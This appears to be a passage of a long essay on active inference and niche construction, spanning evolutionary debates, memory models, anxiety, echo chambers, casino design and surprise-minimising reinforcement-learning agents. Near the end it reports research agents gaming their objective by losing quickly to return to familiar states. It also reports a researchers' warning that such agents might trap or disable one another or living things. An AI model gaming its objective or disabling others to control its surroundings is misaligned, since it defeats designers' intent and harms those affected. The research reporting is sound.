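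The second hall makes the preferred outcome, variety, dependable. This takes a good deal of order. The concert starts on time, the seats are where the tickets indicate, and the audience keeps quiet. A laboratory likewise holds the temperature steady and labels its samples so that an unexpected result will stand out. Someone who prefers new music can therefore make the world more predictable by building a concert hall. The theory doesn't rule out a dull world, though, since the person in the top row of the table would still prefer the house without windows.

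## Does the theory explain niche construction or only redescribe it?

If someone can always find preferences to match what an organism has built, whether a concert hall or a house without windows, the theory may describe the result without explaining it. Biologists had a similar argument about niche construction before active inference was applied to it. They agree that organisms change their surroundings, but disagree about whether the concept adds anything to the theory of natural selection. Constant and colleagues proposed their account partly to support the biologists who think it does.

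### Milk, dams and dung

In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), Laland defends niche construction theory, while his four co-authors doubt that evolutionary biology needs it. The sceptics recognise four evolutionary processes (natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration) because these change how common gene variants are from one generation to the next. In their view, dairy farming set off selection for the ability to digest milk, just as a change in climate might set off selection for other traits, but that doesn't make farming an evolutionary process.

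Laland replies that farming differs from climate because farmers act on information and keep altering the diet for generations, so the strength of selection depends on how many people farm. He argues that earlier selection for farming genes can't explain the change in diet, since no such genes exist. He would therefore count anything that systematically biases selection as an evolutionary process. He adds that biologists using the standard account long believed the gene variants had spread before dairy farming, until researchers sympathetic to his view showed that dairy farming came first. The sceptics answer that standard theory can explain the corrected order just as well. They say niche construction theory can justify its larger claims only if it predicts something that standard theory couldn't explain.

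Part of this dispute is about what the term "evolutionary process" means. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (2022) concludes that niche construction "both is and is not" an evolutionary process. It can be an evolutionary process for the constructed trait, if organisms pass that trait on without genes, but for any other trait it is only a possible cause of evolution. On that analysis, dairying could evolve through niche construction while milk digestion evolves through selection.

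Why organisms and their surroundings suit each other is harder to settle. Laland and Sterelny (2006) quote the biologist George Williams, who held that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa". According to Uller and Helantera (2017), the standard view keeps natural selection as the only explanation of this fit, while advocates of niche construction also give a role to how organisms work. Sceptics defend the standard view by pointing out that selection retains what helps and discards what doesn't, and they see no such filter in niche construction. Parasites competing inside a host, for example, may kill it sooner than they otherwise would. Laland thinks construction usually helps the builder in the short term, because organisms that altered their surroundings at random could not stay alive.

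Richard Dawkins objected in 2004 that most effects organisms have on their environment are by-products. As Constant and colleagues report his argument, a good dam can help a beaver's descendants survive and so preserve the gene variants behind dam-building. The dam's effects on other species don't feed back to those variants in this way. A beaver's dung also changes the pond, but that doesn't make it an adaptation like the dam. Dawkins concluded that biologists should abandon the phrase "niche construction".

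### Expectations as a filter

Constant and colleagues try to supply the filter that sceptics say is missing. Natural selection retains organisms whose inherited expectations suit the conditions they live in. When those organisms act to bring about what they expect, they should therefore tend to create conditions that suit them, where fit is measured by free energy. Constant and Friston call niche construction an "evolutionary ratchet" for this reason.

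This reasonably answers the objection that the changes are random, but a change can follow from evolved expectations and still do harm. Each parasite feeds as selection has prepared it to, but its expectations guide only its own next meal, so the combined feeding of many parasites may kill the host.

The reply to Dawkins is weaker. Constant and colleagues say his distinction between adaptations and by-products matters less than he thought, because both can contribute to the fit between organism and environment. But the distinction helps explain why beavers build elaborate dams and do nothing comparable with their dung. In principle, a researcher could use free energy to recover the difference, by estimating how well beavers' sensations match their expectations with the dam, without it, and with the dam in place but the dung removed. Constant and colleagues suggest comparing free energy over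 time across pairings of organism and niche that differ in how informative the niche is, but they did not make the comparison.

### Well attuned and childless

Free energy depends on how well an organism's model accounts for its sensations, while natural selection depends on how many descendants the organism leaves. Bruineberg and colleagues acknowledge that fitness in evolutionary biology strictly means reproductive success, which requires an animal to stay alive long enough to reproduce. Both measures therefore depend on survival, but an animal that does well on one can do badly on the other. A neutered house cat may live for fifteen years in warm, predictable rooms and have no kittens. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so intensely for a few weeks that stress hormones make their immune systems fail and they die, but many leave offspring.

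Constant and colleagues describe the fittest phenotype as the one most likely to be found in a niche. That probability is different from the one an organism's model gives to its sensations. For example, a cautious clone of water flea might stay in deep, dark water, average 0.2 nats of surprisal an hour and leave one surviving offspring per parent, while a bold clone feeds near the surface, averages 0.6 nats and leaves three. If the clones start in equal numbers, after five generations there are 243 bold fleas for every cautious one. The surprisal of finding a cautious flea in a random draw is then 5.5 nats, even though the cautious flea's own sensations are less surprising to it than the bold flea's are to the bold flea.

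The same gap affects the claim by Constant and colleagues that natural selection is a form of Bayesian model selection, in which evidence decides between models. The two do have formulas of the same form:

new share = old share × offspring per parent / average offspring per parent

new probability = old probability × P(o | model) / P(o)

But the formulas describe the same process only if the number of offspring is proportional to the evidence for the organism's model. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the bold fleas have more offspring even though the evidence for the cautious fleas' model is greater.

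A defender could revise the model so that a short, fertile life near the surface counts as what a flea expects. The bold fleas would then have the lower surprisal. But if we had to count offspring to choose the model, its free energy can't also explain why some fleas leave more offspring than others. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher would have to measure the fleas' expectations without counting offspring, and then predict reproduction from them.

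Free energy is better suited to a more modest claim that Laland makes in Scott-Phillips and colleagues. He says it is more accurate to describe selection as favouring niche construction that improves survival or growth, rather than reproductive success. Activities that help now may not help over many generations, because their effects build up. A measure of how an organism is doing during its lifetime could help study the short-term benefit, even if it can't predict which lineage will outcompete the others.

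### Three causal patterns

Fabry (2021), in *Limiting the explanatory scope of extended active inference*, argues that the extended active inference account of Constant and colleagues tries to cover three kinds of cause: selective niche construction, which works across generations; developmental niche construction, which works within a lifetime; and what she calls organism–niche coordination dynamics, the moment-to-moment adjustment between an organism and its surroundings. She thinks the account can shed light on this coordination but doesn't adequately capture the other two.

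The milk example shows what is missing in the case of selection. Suppose that the variant for digesting milk makes up 10% of the gene copies in a population, and that once people keep cattle, each copy of it leaves 5% more descendants than the alternative. Its share in the next generation is

0.10 × 1.05 / (0.10 × 1.05 + 0.90) = 0.1045

Without the extra descendants, the gene variant's share would stay at 10%. The explanation therefore needs inherited variation and a difference in how many descendants people leave. The free energy of someone drinking a glass of milk includes neither. A person who gets a stomach ache after every glass may come to expect it, which lowers the surprisal but does not bring the gene variant into the population.

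The formalism suits coordination much better. A walker who steps around a puddle sees it, guesses its depth, moves and looks again. Free energy can describe each part of this loop, and completing the loop does not require reproduction.

Fabry's argument applies less clearly to development, since active inference does include learning over a lifetime. In the desire-path simulation, the stubborn agent's past steps affected what it learned later, but its body never changed. An active-inference model could represent the water flea's helmet as a response to a chemical from predators, but developmental biology would have to supply the details, such as when the chemical acts and which tissue it affects.

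Researchers could instead build a separate model for each pattern and use free energy to connect them. This might help them compare processes that take seconds with processes that take centuries. However, the explanation of why milk digestion spread would still depend on differences in reproduction, even if someone also wrote it in terms of free energy.

### Testing a principle through its models

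More broadly, the critics complain that no observation could count against the free-energy principle. If every behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs, a beaver that builds a dam and one that doesn't can both be minimising free energy. Friston has accepted that the principle is not falsifiable, and has compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. He argues that researchers should judge a principle by the models it helps them build, which can be wrong.

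To make informative predictions, a model of niche construction would need estimates of an animal's preferences and confidence that don't come from the building it is supposed to explain. The same is true in physics. From Hamilton's principle and the strength of gravity, a physicist can calculate that a pendulum one metre long should take about two seconds to swing out and back. If it took three, the physicist would look for a mistake in the model of the pendulum, not in the principle. The prediction is still informative because the physicist measured the length and gravity without using the time of the swing.

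The desire-path model could meet this standard. A researcher could first measure how quickly each animal abandons a blocked route in a maze it can't alter, then let the same animals cross ground that becomes easier to walk on with use. If the model is right, animals that were slow to give up should wear more shortcuts than those that gave up at once. The result could count against the model as long as the researcher fixed the estimates from the maze before looking at the shortcuts.

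When Constant and colleagues published their account, no one had yet run ecologically realistic tests of this kind. Their approach also covered only positive feedback, in which construction improves the fit for a single species. They left cases in which construction harms the builders for later work, and warned that the full complexity of ecological inheritance might make the calculations intractable. For now, their account can help explain how a path forms, provided someone specifies the walker's beliefs and the ground's response, but it mostly redescribes how a constructed niche changes a population's genes.

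### Remember more or slow the world down

In *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2023), Lee, Flack and Krakauer study a similar problem without the free-energy principle. They ask when an organism should slow changes in its surroundings instead of learning to keep up with them. Their revised paper, *Constructing stability* (2024), keeps most of the model but reaches a different conclusion about when stabilising the surroundings can last.

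Imagine an animal that looks for food on the left or the right. In the main example, the better side has the food about 60% of the time. At each step there is a probability of 1/T that the better side switches, so the environment lasts about T steps between switches. The animal gets a noisy reading of the odds and combines it with what it remembers:

new estimate = (1 − β) × latest reading + β × old estimate

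Its memory lasts about m = −1/ln β steps, or 9.5 steps when β is 0.9. The animal's fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real odds and its own, the same measure that gave the gap between the host's and the guest's expectations. The model therefore shares some of its mathematics with active inference. But the animals have no preferred sensations and don't score plans by expected free energy. Instead, strategies compete, and the better-fitting ones spread.

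A long memory averages out the noise in the readings, but after a switch it keeps the animal looking on the wrong side. Leaving out a constant that makes little difference in slow environments, Lee and colleagues write the trade-off as

cost = A m² / T − (1 − m/T) B ln m

A measures the cost of an outdated memory and B the benefit of averaging. When T is large, the cost is lowest near

m = √(B T / 2A)

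The best memory length therefore grows with the square root of T. If the environment changes 100 times more slowly, the animal should remember for only about 10 times as long, and its remaining mismatch with the environment falls to about a tenth.

Some animals in the model can also change how often the environment switches:

probability of a switch = (1/T) × [1 + α v² / (d² + v²)]

Here d is the distance between the animal's estimate and the truth, and v sets how accurate the estimate must be to have much effect. A negative α makes the animal a stabiliser, and a positive one makes it a destabiliser. In one example with T = 5, v = 0.1 and α = −0.95, a stabiliser with a perfect estimate reduces the probability of a switch from 0.20 to 0.01. If its estimate is off by 0.1, it reduces it only to 0.105. These animals can preserve only conditions they already know well, whereas the stubborn agent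 on the grid changed ground it was wrong about.

### When stabilising pays

In the 2023 version, Lee and colleagues add the costs of precise senses, of stabilising the environment and of coping with many different conditions in a short time. The last of these is log₂(1 + 1/m), which falls as memory lasts longer. If two animals have equally precise senses, stabilising pays when

reduction in mismatch + μ × reduction in coping cost > χ × cost of stabilising

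The weights μ and χ set how much each cost matters. For example, reducing the probability of a switch from 0.20 to 0.01 has a stabilising cost of 0.62 bits. By the square-root rule, an animal whose best memory length was 2 steps should now remember for about 9, which reduces its coping cost by 0.43 bits. Ignoring the benefit of a better fit, stabilising is worthwhile only if μ is at least 1.4 times χ. The word "outsourcing" in the title can be misleading, because the stabiliser keeps its memories for longer and saves effort by having fewer changes to keep up with.

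Lee and colleagues predict from this that stabilising will evolve when neural tissue is costly, the environment is variable and the ability to represent many conditions is useful. (One figure caption says that a high μ favours destabilisers, but the main text says the opposite, which fits the prediction.) In both versions of the paper, they also recognise that others can benefit from a stable environment without helping to maintain it.

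The 2024 version focuses on this free-riding. Suppose a few passive animals enter a population of stabilisers. With slightly fewer stabilisers, the environment changes a little faster, so the stabilisers remember for slightly too long. Passive animals with a memory suited to the new speed fit better and spread, which makes the environment change even faster. This can continue until no stabilisers are left. Stabilisers can also invade a passive population, so neither strategy is secure. Lee and colleagues find that stabilisers can survive if they keep the benefits to themselves, for example by hiding food or marking trails with scents that competitors can't detect.

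### Predictions that could fail

The square-root rule is precise enough to test. If an environment switched 100 times less often, the rule predicts that memory should last 10 times longer, so a memory that became 100 times longer would count against it. The 2024 paper also connects the rule to body size by assuming that animals of every size live through about the same number of environmental switches, and that lifespan grows with the fourth root of body mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another should then live 10 times as long and have a memory about 3.2 times as long. However, Lee cautions in a Complexity Science Hub summary that how long elephants remember may depend more on other costs or on their social lives.

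Confirming the square-root rule would not favour this model over active inference, because an active-inference agent could follow the same rule. It could track a slowly drifting quantity from noisy readings with a standard Bayesian filter, whose memory also grows with the square root of the time over which the quantity changes. Confirming the rule would show that animals balance old and new evidence efficiently, which both approaches allow.

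In *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, Lambert and Kussell (2014) switched *E. coli* between two sugars, glucose and lactose. The bacteria passed on stable proteins for using lactose to their descendants, a form of memory that greatly shortened the delay in growth when lactose returned. The benefit appeared when the cycles lasted an intermediate time, between one and ten generations. This supports the idea that the value of memory depends on how fast conditions change. But the experimenters controlled the sugar supply, so the bacteria had no chance to stabilise it. In 2024, Lee and colleagues still described it as an open experimental question how organisms might use niche construction to speed up or slow down changes in their environment.

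Testing what happens when organisms share an environment would better separate the accounts. Constant and colleagues expect a place that many organisms use to become more informative and so attract more use. In the model by Lee and colleagues, organisms that stabilise their environment lose their secure position when competitors share the benefits. An experimenter could take bacteria that keep the acidity around them steady with almost no loss of fitness, and grow them alongside passive bacteria for many generations. In some cultures the two kinds would share a flask, and in others each lineage would have its own droplet. If Lee and colleagues are right, the stabilisers should persist in the droplets but not reliably in the flask. The loss of fitness must be small because ordinary free-riding theory already predicts that organisms that give up fitness to produce a shared benefit will lose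 to those that don't.

Existing examples don't settle the question. A beaver family that maintains its own lodge keeps much of the benefit, as the model requires. But capuchins leave their anvils and hammer stones where others can use them, and the sites still last for years. If most users are relatives, the benefit may stay largely within the family, but the model does not include kinship.

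## When does a world made predictable harm those who live in it?

Constant and colleagues left harmful niche construction for later work, though they speculated that a place can become too salient to keep suiting those who depend on it. An environment can also harm its inhabitants while closely matching their expectations, because those expectations may be mistaken or may serve someone else's interests.

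### A house without spiders

Someone who is afraid of spiders can seal the windows, clear out the garage and ask a housemate to check the bedroom every night. The house then matches their preferences, but the fear persists because nothing in the house contradicts it.

*Simulating the computational mechanisms of cognitive and behavioral psychotherapeutic interventions* (Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek, 2021) models an agent that sees a spider and either approaches it or runs away. The agent has an explicit belief about whether the spider is dangerous, and learned associations about what approaching each kind of spider leads to. Serious harm carries a penalty of 12, while high arousal and unpleasant feelings each carry a penalty of 1 every time they occur. Running away has a total penalty of 3, because the agent is highly aroused once and feels bad twice, the second time because it is missing something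 it wanted to do. Ignoring anything it might learn, the agent should run if it thinks the chance of harm is above roughly one in four.

An agent that firmly believed the spider was dangerous, and whose beliefs strongly influenced its feelings, kept avoiding it for 100 trials. The agent chose partly at random, but not randomly enough to discover that the spider was harmless. Smith and colleagues call this behaviour "internally rational" because it is the best choice given the agent's beliefs.

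The agent was then prevented from running away, as in exposure therapy. Agents that began with only a 10% belief that the spider was safe typically needed 100 to 200 trials before they consistently approached it. What they learned depended on how strongly their explicit beliefs influenced their feelings. If the influence was strong, the agent came to believe the spider was safe but kept its old associations with dangerous spiders, so its fear could return if it thought of danger again. If the influence was weak, the agent still thought the spider was dangerous but stopped associating it with harm, which should make a relapse less likely.

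Active inference therefore predicts that avoidance will sustain a fear, once a modeller has specified the fear and the costs. This prediction isn't unique to active inference. Smith and colleagues note that older models of learning from reward and punishment also imply that avoidance prevents the observations that would end it. Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, used such a model to study the choices of 101 people under threat of electric shock. In either approach, avoidance alone explains little about the origin of the fear. As *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* points out, avoidance can slow the loss of a belief but cannot strengthen it.

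A home arranged around an addiction works differently, because its owner gets plenty of evidence. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett report the philosopher and economist Don Ross's argument that elephants and baboons sometimes get drunk but cannot become addicted, because they cannot cultivate a supply of alcohol. People can distil it and keep it at home. If a drinker with a full cabinet expects an evening drink with a probability of 0.95, each drink has a surprisal of only 0.05 nats, however much damage it does. Active inference can accommodate this case but doesn't predict it, since it could explain an empty cabinet just as easily by a preference for sobriety.

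### A home arranged for calm

Preventing surprises can also help people. Constant, Bervoets and colleagues (2018), in *Precise Worlds for Certain Minds*, apply niche construction to autism. They start from a theory that autistic people give high precision to prediction errors whatever the context, and so treat chance variation as something to learn from. On this theory, if a bus is late by chance, an autistic passenger will revise the expected arrival time more than other passengers do, and revise it again after the next chance delay.

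Fixed routines, an orderly home and carers who always use a word in the same sense make surroundings more reliable by reducing variation. Constant and colleagues cite evidence that repetitive behaviour declines as autistic children develop, while insistence on sameness persists or grows. They suggest that the children gradually build surroundings that provide enough certainty for the repetitive behaviour to ease, but come to depend more on those surroundings.

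One clinical report describes a 34-year-old woman who had collected and sorted objects in her flat since she was 16. Each object reminded her of when and where she got it. She said that without them she would no longer know who she was. If a relative had cleared the flat to help her, she would have lost much of what connected her to her past.

Her flat and the house without spiders both keep disturbance out, but they don't call for the same remedy. Exposure gave the frightened agent evidence it lacked. According to Constant and colleagues, an autistic person already learns too much from variation, so more of it would not help in the same way.

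Active inference predicts that people whose expectations shift most after chance variation should gain most from routine, and a study could disprove this. However, Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the premise lacks supporting evidence, and they cite an experiment in which autistic participants adjusted to changing odds of reward much as other people did. Bervoets, Milton and Van de Cruys (2021), in *Autism and intolerance of uncertainty*, called the two "an ill-fitting pair", although Bervoets and Van de Cruys had helped to write Constant and colleagues' earlier paper. Researchers are still working out how to measure what the theory describes. *Participatory Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Introspective Predictive Processing Inventory* presents a questionnaire for this purpose, developed with autistic people.

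### When the palms die

Surroundings that once helped can keep guiding behaviour after conditions change. If disease killed the palms near the capuchins' anvils, for example, the oil, shells and hammer stones left there would still draw young monkeys to a place without nuts.

The more often a site has provided food, the longer an animal can go on expecting food there after it runs out. Suppose an old monkey has found nuts on 90 of 100 visits and a young one on 9 of 10, so both put the chance of finding nuts at 0.9. If they weigh all their visits equally, the young monkey's estimate falls to 0.5 after 8 failures, and the old one's only after 80.

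Giving recent visits more weight shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. In the model by Lee and colleagues, an animal whose memory lengthens from 2 steps to 9 as it stabilizes its surroundings takes about 6 steps to lose half of an outdated estimate, up from between 1 and 2. Preventing small changes therefore makes the animal slower to respond to a large change that it can't prevent.

An active-inference model could predict how long such a mismatch would last, given how quickly the animal learns and how quickly the traces fade. But any model of learning with a long memory would also predict a delay, and none of these models would predict the disease. The speculation that a niche can become too salient comes closest to a distinctive prediction, but Constant and colleagues don't say how much salience is too much. The loop they describe, in which use of a place attracts more use, also doesn't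 depend on whether the place still provides anything.

### Fifteen agents and two ideas

People who learn mainly from one another may lack the kind of check a monkey has when it finds no nuts at an anvil. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) simulates networks of 15 agents that form opinions about two ideas, only one of which can be true. At each step, every agent posts a hashtag for one of the ideas, usually the one it believes, and reads a post by one of its neighbours. From these posts it infers what its neighbours believe and which idea is true. Nothing in the simulation makes either idea true, so the agents learn only from one another.

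The agents have a built-in confirmation bias. By default, they assume that someone who believes an idea will post its hashtag 73% of the time, but they assume that people who believe the true idea post its hashtag more reliably. By the paper's formula, this assumed reliability is 80% at the weakest bias tested and 98% at the strongest. Since each agent thinks its own opinion is probably right, it expects to learn most from neighbours who agree with it. Expected free energy favours informative actions, so the agent tends to read those neighbours.

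This assumption also makes agents treat repetition as evidence. Suppose an agent is undecided between ideas A and B, but sure that a certain neighbour believes A. At the strongest bias, another post for A from that neighbour has a probability of 0.98 if A is true and 0.73 if B is true, so it raises the odds on A by about a third. After ten such posts the agent is about 95% sure of A, although the neighbour has only repeated an opinion the agent already knew.

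Albarracin and colleagues ran each combination of settings 100 times. They measured polarisation as the gap between the highest and lowest belief in one of the ideas after 100 steps. In sparse networks, where any two agents had a 20% chance of a link, opposed camps formed even when the bias was weak, because unconnected agents settled on an idea independently. Denser networks reached agreement more often, but a strong bias could still polarise most runs when the chance of a link was 80%. Polarisation also increased when agents formed a habit of reading the same neighbours, especially if the bias was strong.

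The paper is inconsistent about the effect of agents expecting their neighbours to change their minds often. According to the results section, this expectation increased polarisation at lower levels of bias and made little difference at higher ones. The discussion instead describes it as protecting against echo chambers, because it leads agents to check on a wider range of neighbours.

The simulation shows how a group can become certain without evidence. It can't show whether the group would keep an error despite contrary evidence, because the agents receive no signals from outside the group. Albarracin and colleagues suggest adding such signals in future work. The simulation also has no unbiased group for comparison. Without the bias, an agent could infer from a post what its neighbour believes, but would learn nothing about which idea is true.

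Active inference accommodates the harm of echo chambers more than it predicts it, because modellers build in the assumption that largely produces them. They assume that people give more weight to evidence from those who seem to share their view of the world. *The nature of beliefs and believing* offers a reason for this, which is that deeply held beliefs are hard to change. But echo chambers also form in models with different starting assumptions. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021) derives them from limited attention alone. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes work by Fränken and Pilditch in which they arise from Bayesian updating as information cascades through a fixed network, even if no individual is biased. We therefore can't tell which of these processes produced an echo chamber just from the fact that it exists.

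### The casino

People in an echo chamber help create the surroundings that mislead them. In other cases, one party builds the niche and another is harmed by it. This can happen by accident, as when a stubborn agent among flexible ones establishes a custom that suits only itself. Timms and Spurrett focus on a more targeted case, which they call hostile scaffolding. They define scaffolding as any external structure that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a calendar. It is hostile if it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves those of someone else who influenced its placement or design.

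The main example is the casino, where players must decide whether to stop playing. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that used a player's history to estimate how much they could lose before leaving. Shortly before this "pain point", an employee called a Luck Ambassador would offer them vouchers for a meal, a show or more gambling. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credits directly to the machine. Learning to predict players makes the casino's own world more predictable.

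Slot machines also mislead players about the odds. On early machines, the spinning reels determined the result, so a patient observer could estimate the chances by watching them. On later ones, a random number generator determines the result and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels has 20 visible stops, one of them with the jackpot symbol. The odds of a jackpot appear to be 1 in 8,000. But if the generator chooses among 64 virtual stops for each reel, and only one of those corresponds to the jackpot symbol, the actual odds are 1 in 262,144.

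The designer can assign many of the other virtual stops to the blanks on either side of the jackpot symbol. If 12 of the 64 are assigned to those blanks, a reel will narrowly miss the symbol 19% of the time, compared with 10% on a reel whose stops are all equally likely. Several studies have found that near misses keep people playing longer, although not all researchers accept this.

Players learn little about these odds from losing. Even 8,000 spins without a jackpot, which would take more than 13 hours at ten spins a minute, favour the real odds over the displayed ones by only 2.6 to 1. Counting the jackpot symbols on individual reels would be much quicker, since an honest machine should show about 15 in 100 spins and this one would show about 5. But the design encourages players to trust the reels. Timms and Spurrett describe handles that imitated the feel of loaded springs, and stop buttons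 that made people play longer without affecting the result.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that people could rarely exploit others through shared resources. Someone who printed false underground maps, for example, would struggle to mislead a chosen victim, let alone profit from it. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino doesn't need a chosen victim, controls the whole building and tracks how each player responds. Phones make similar tracking possible elsewhere. *Digital Slot Machines* compares casinos with social media platforms, and the same worry applies to recommender systems and chatbots.

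Active inference can describe both sides of this arrangement. The casino's managers act to keep people playing, which is the outcome they prefer, while the player's generative model of the reels differs from the generative process inside the machine. But the theory doesn't predict that the arrangement will harm the player. Constant and colleagues proposed the sum of free energies as a score of mutual fit, with a low sum indicating a good fit. An absorbed player and the managers may both seldom be surprised, in which case the sum would be low and the casino and player would be rated as well suited. Recognising the harm requires a separate account of the player's interests, such as their savings or their health.

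### Evidence that would have come anyway

Surprisal depends on a single model, whereas the support that an observation gives to a belief depends on how probable a rival belief would have made it:

support = ln P(o | belief) − ln P(o | rival)

Suppose a dangerous spider bites on one approach in five and a harmless one never bites. Someone who approaches ten times without being bitten has evidence of about 9 to 1 that the spider is harmless. Someone who runs away ten times isn't bitten either, but would have avoided a bite with either kind of spider. Their evidence is 1 to 1, so ten encounters that went as expected do not support the fear.

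People get better evidence for their beliefs from actions that could have failed. A walker who tries to move a fallen tree from a path finds out whether they are strong enough. But success supports only a belief about what the walker can do, not a belief that the path was worth clearing. A drinker who keeps a full liquor cabinet is also right about what will happen each evening. When people have arranged the world to confirm a model, its success is weak evidence that the model is good for them or for anyone else who has to live in that world.

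## Do artificial agents reshape their surroundings to make them predictable?

When Kaiser and Hamann evolved simulated robots and selected them only for correct predictions, many of the robots turned on the spot. Other researchers have given a similar objective to agents that learn by trial and error, and some of these agents do bring their surroundings under control. Most AI agents in use today are instead rewarded for completing tasks, so predictable surroundings are only a means to that end.

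### A reward for the familiar

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The reward is usually a score that the designers choose, such as points in a game. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used a reward that depends only on how familiar the agent's situation is:

reward = ln p(state)

Here p is a simple statistical model that the agent fits to what it has seen since the episode began, so the reward is surprisal with the sign reversed. In the paper's small version of Tetris, for example, the model tracks how often each of the 40 squares has held a block, so a block in a usually empty square lowers the agent's reward.

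Active-inference agents usually start with preferences that someone has specified, but a SMiRL agent starts with none and comes to prefer whatever has become familiar. It also receives the current settings of its own model, so it can learn that an unfamiliar state now may lead to familiar ones later. Researchers can still steer it by giving the model examples in advance. When Berseth and colleagues started the model with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent stacked its Tetris blocks to imitate the pattern.

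The experiments compared SMiRL with two methods that seek novelty and with an "oracle" that learned from the game's own score. In Tetris, the SMiRL agent learned to play without losing and did as well as the oracle, while the novelty seekers built ever more varied piles and got worse. In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to avoid fireballs. With SMiRL, a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. The novelty seekers learned to jump off both the cliff and the pedestal. The comparisons used six training runs per method for the games and twelve for the humanoids.

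In a fourth setting, the haunted house, enemies chase the agent until it finds a room they can't enter. The doors are in different places each time, so the agent has to accept more surprise at first to have less later. An agent trained with SMiRL alone never explored enough to reach the room, but it did reach it once the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to produce useful behaviour only in unstable environments, where disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. They tested environments for instability by estimating entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's states vary. In one of the Doom scenes, SMiRL reduced entropy by 43.1 compared with acting at random, and seeking novelty made almost no difference. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL reduced it by only 2.9, while seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. Since most Atari games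 are more like Berzerk, they expected SMiRL to do poorly on them.

Even in unstable games, the agents found a version of the dark room by losing quickly. In Doom they ended the episode as soon as they could, because that returned them to the familiar opening scene. In Tetris they could do the same by stacking pieces in a single tower. Berseth and colleagues had to make the Doom player invulnerable during training and let the Tetris episode continue after a loss. The agents' good play therefore depended partly on the researchers removing an easier way to avoid surprise.

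### The shelter in the drawing

A drawing in the SMiRL paper illustrates the idea well by showing a robot building a shelter to escape changeable weather, but no agent in the experiments built one, and most of what the agents learned was not niche construction. Dodging a fireball changes the agent's position but not the enemy. Reaching the safe room is niche choice, like the walker taking a lane on the far side of the wood. Tetris comes closest because the agent removes rows from the board, but new pieces keep falling, so it has to keep clearing them.

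### Stopping what moves

In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang, Berseth and colleagues studied agents that see only part of their world. One test has an empty room and a room with five moving particles. The agent sees a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 area and can "tag" a nearby particle to stop it for the rest of the episode. When rewarded for familiar observations, as in SMiRL, the agent often hid in the empty room.

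Rhinehart and colleagues therefore based the reward on the agent's beliefs, which also cover things the agent can't currently see. There are several ways to do this, and they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a particle wanders evenly over ten squares. The table gives three measures, in nats, of the agent's beliefs about the particle over a long episode.

| What the agent does | Uncertainty at each moment | Spread of its beliefs over the episode | Change in its beliefs |
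|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Watches the particle move | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises only its uncertainty at each moment can be satisfied with watching. To minimise the spread as well, it has to stop the particle. The paper's main method, IC2, penalises change:

reward = −KL[current belief ‖ average belief so far]

Under this formula, an agent that stays equally ignorant throughout scores as well as one that stops the particle. In practice the agents did not stay ignorant, perhaps because even a glimpse of a particle changes what they believe. A second policy, trained only to explore, also provided the experience that taught the model that the particles exist.

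Rhinehart and colleagues tested each method in 150 trials per setting, 50 for each of three training runs. IC2 agents found the particles and stopped them. Agents rewarded only for information sought out the particles, watched them and left them moving. In a room with a bouncing box, IC2 agents tended to approach the box and freeze it, while agents rewarded for both low spread and information trapped it against a wall. In another Doom scene, agents that minimised only the spread shot the nearest monsters and then kept looking at the area they had cleared.

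Stopping the particles is niche construction for the sake of predictability, at least within an episode, because the agents got no other reward for it. But the designers had given them an action that permanently stops a particle, and few things in the world are that easy to control. Rhinehart and colleagues also warn that several robots with this reward might learn to trap or disable one another, and that one robot might do the same to living things.

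### Agents that came later

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried to overcome SMiRL's dependence on unstable surroundings. Their agent either minimises or maximises surprise in each episode. It learns which to choose from how far the resulting entropy is from what random behaviour would produce:

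score = |entropy reached − entropy under random behaviour| / entropy under random behaviour

An agent that only minimised surprise caught butterflies, because they flew about at random, but it stood still in an unchanging maze and scored zero in the Atari game Freeway. The adaptive agent, which seeks influence over how predictable the world is, found the maze's goal and caught more than half of the butterflies on a large map. On a small map, it learned to avoid them. Keeping them in the air changed the entropy about as much as catching them did, so such an agent may leave the world less predictable.

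Active-inference agents have also improved, but designers supply their goals. *AXIOM* (2025) reports an agent that outperformed popular reinforcement-learning methods on simple games when each had only 10,000 steps of experience. The researchers have not tried it on complicated control tasks. According to *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), AXIOM learns from images and a reward, so it seeks points rather than familiarity for its own sake. The agents in *EcoNet* (2025) plan a household's energy use, also with preferences set in advance.

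The choice between active inference and reinforcement learning may therefore matter less than the choice of goals. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which the two methods often perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes an engineering case for active inference and expresses hope for wider adoption, which suggests that it is still uncommon in practice.

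### Trails and playbooks

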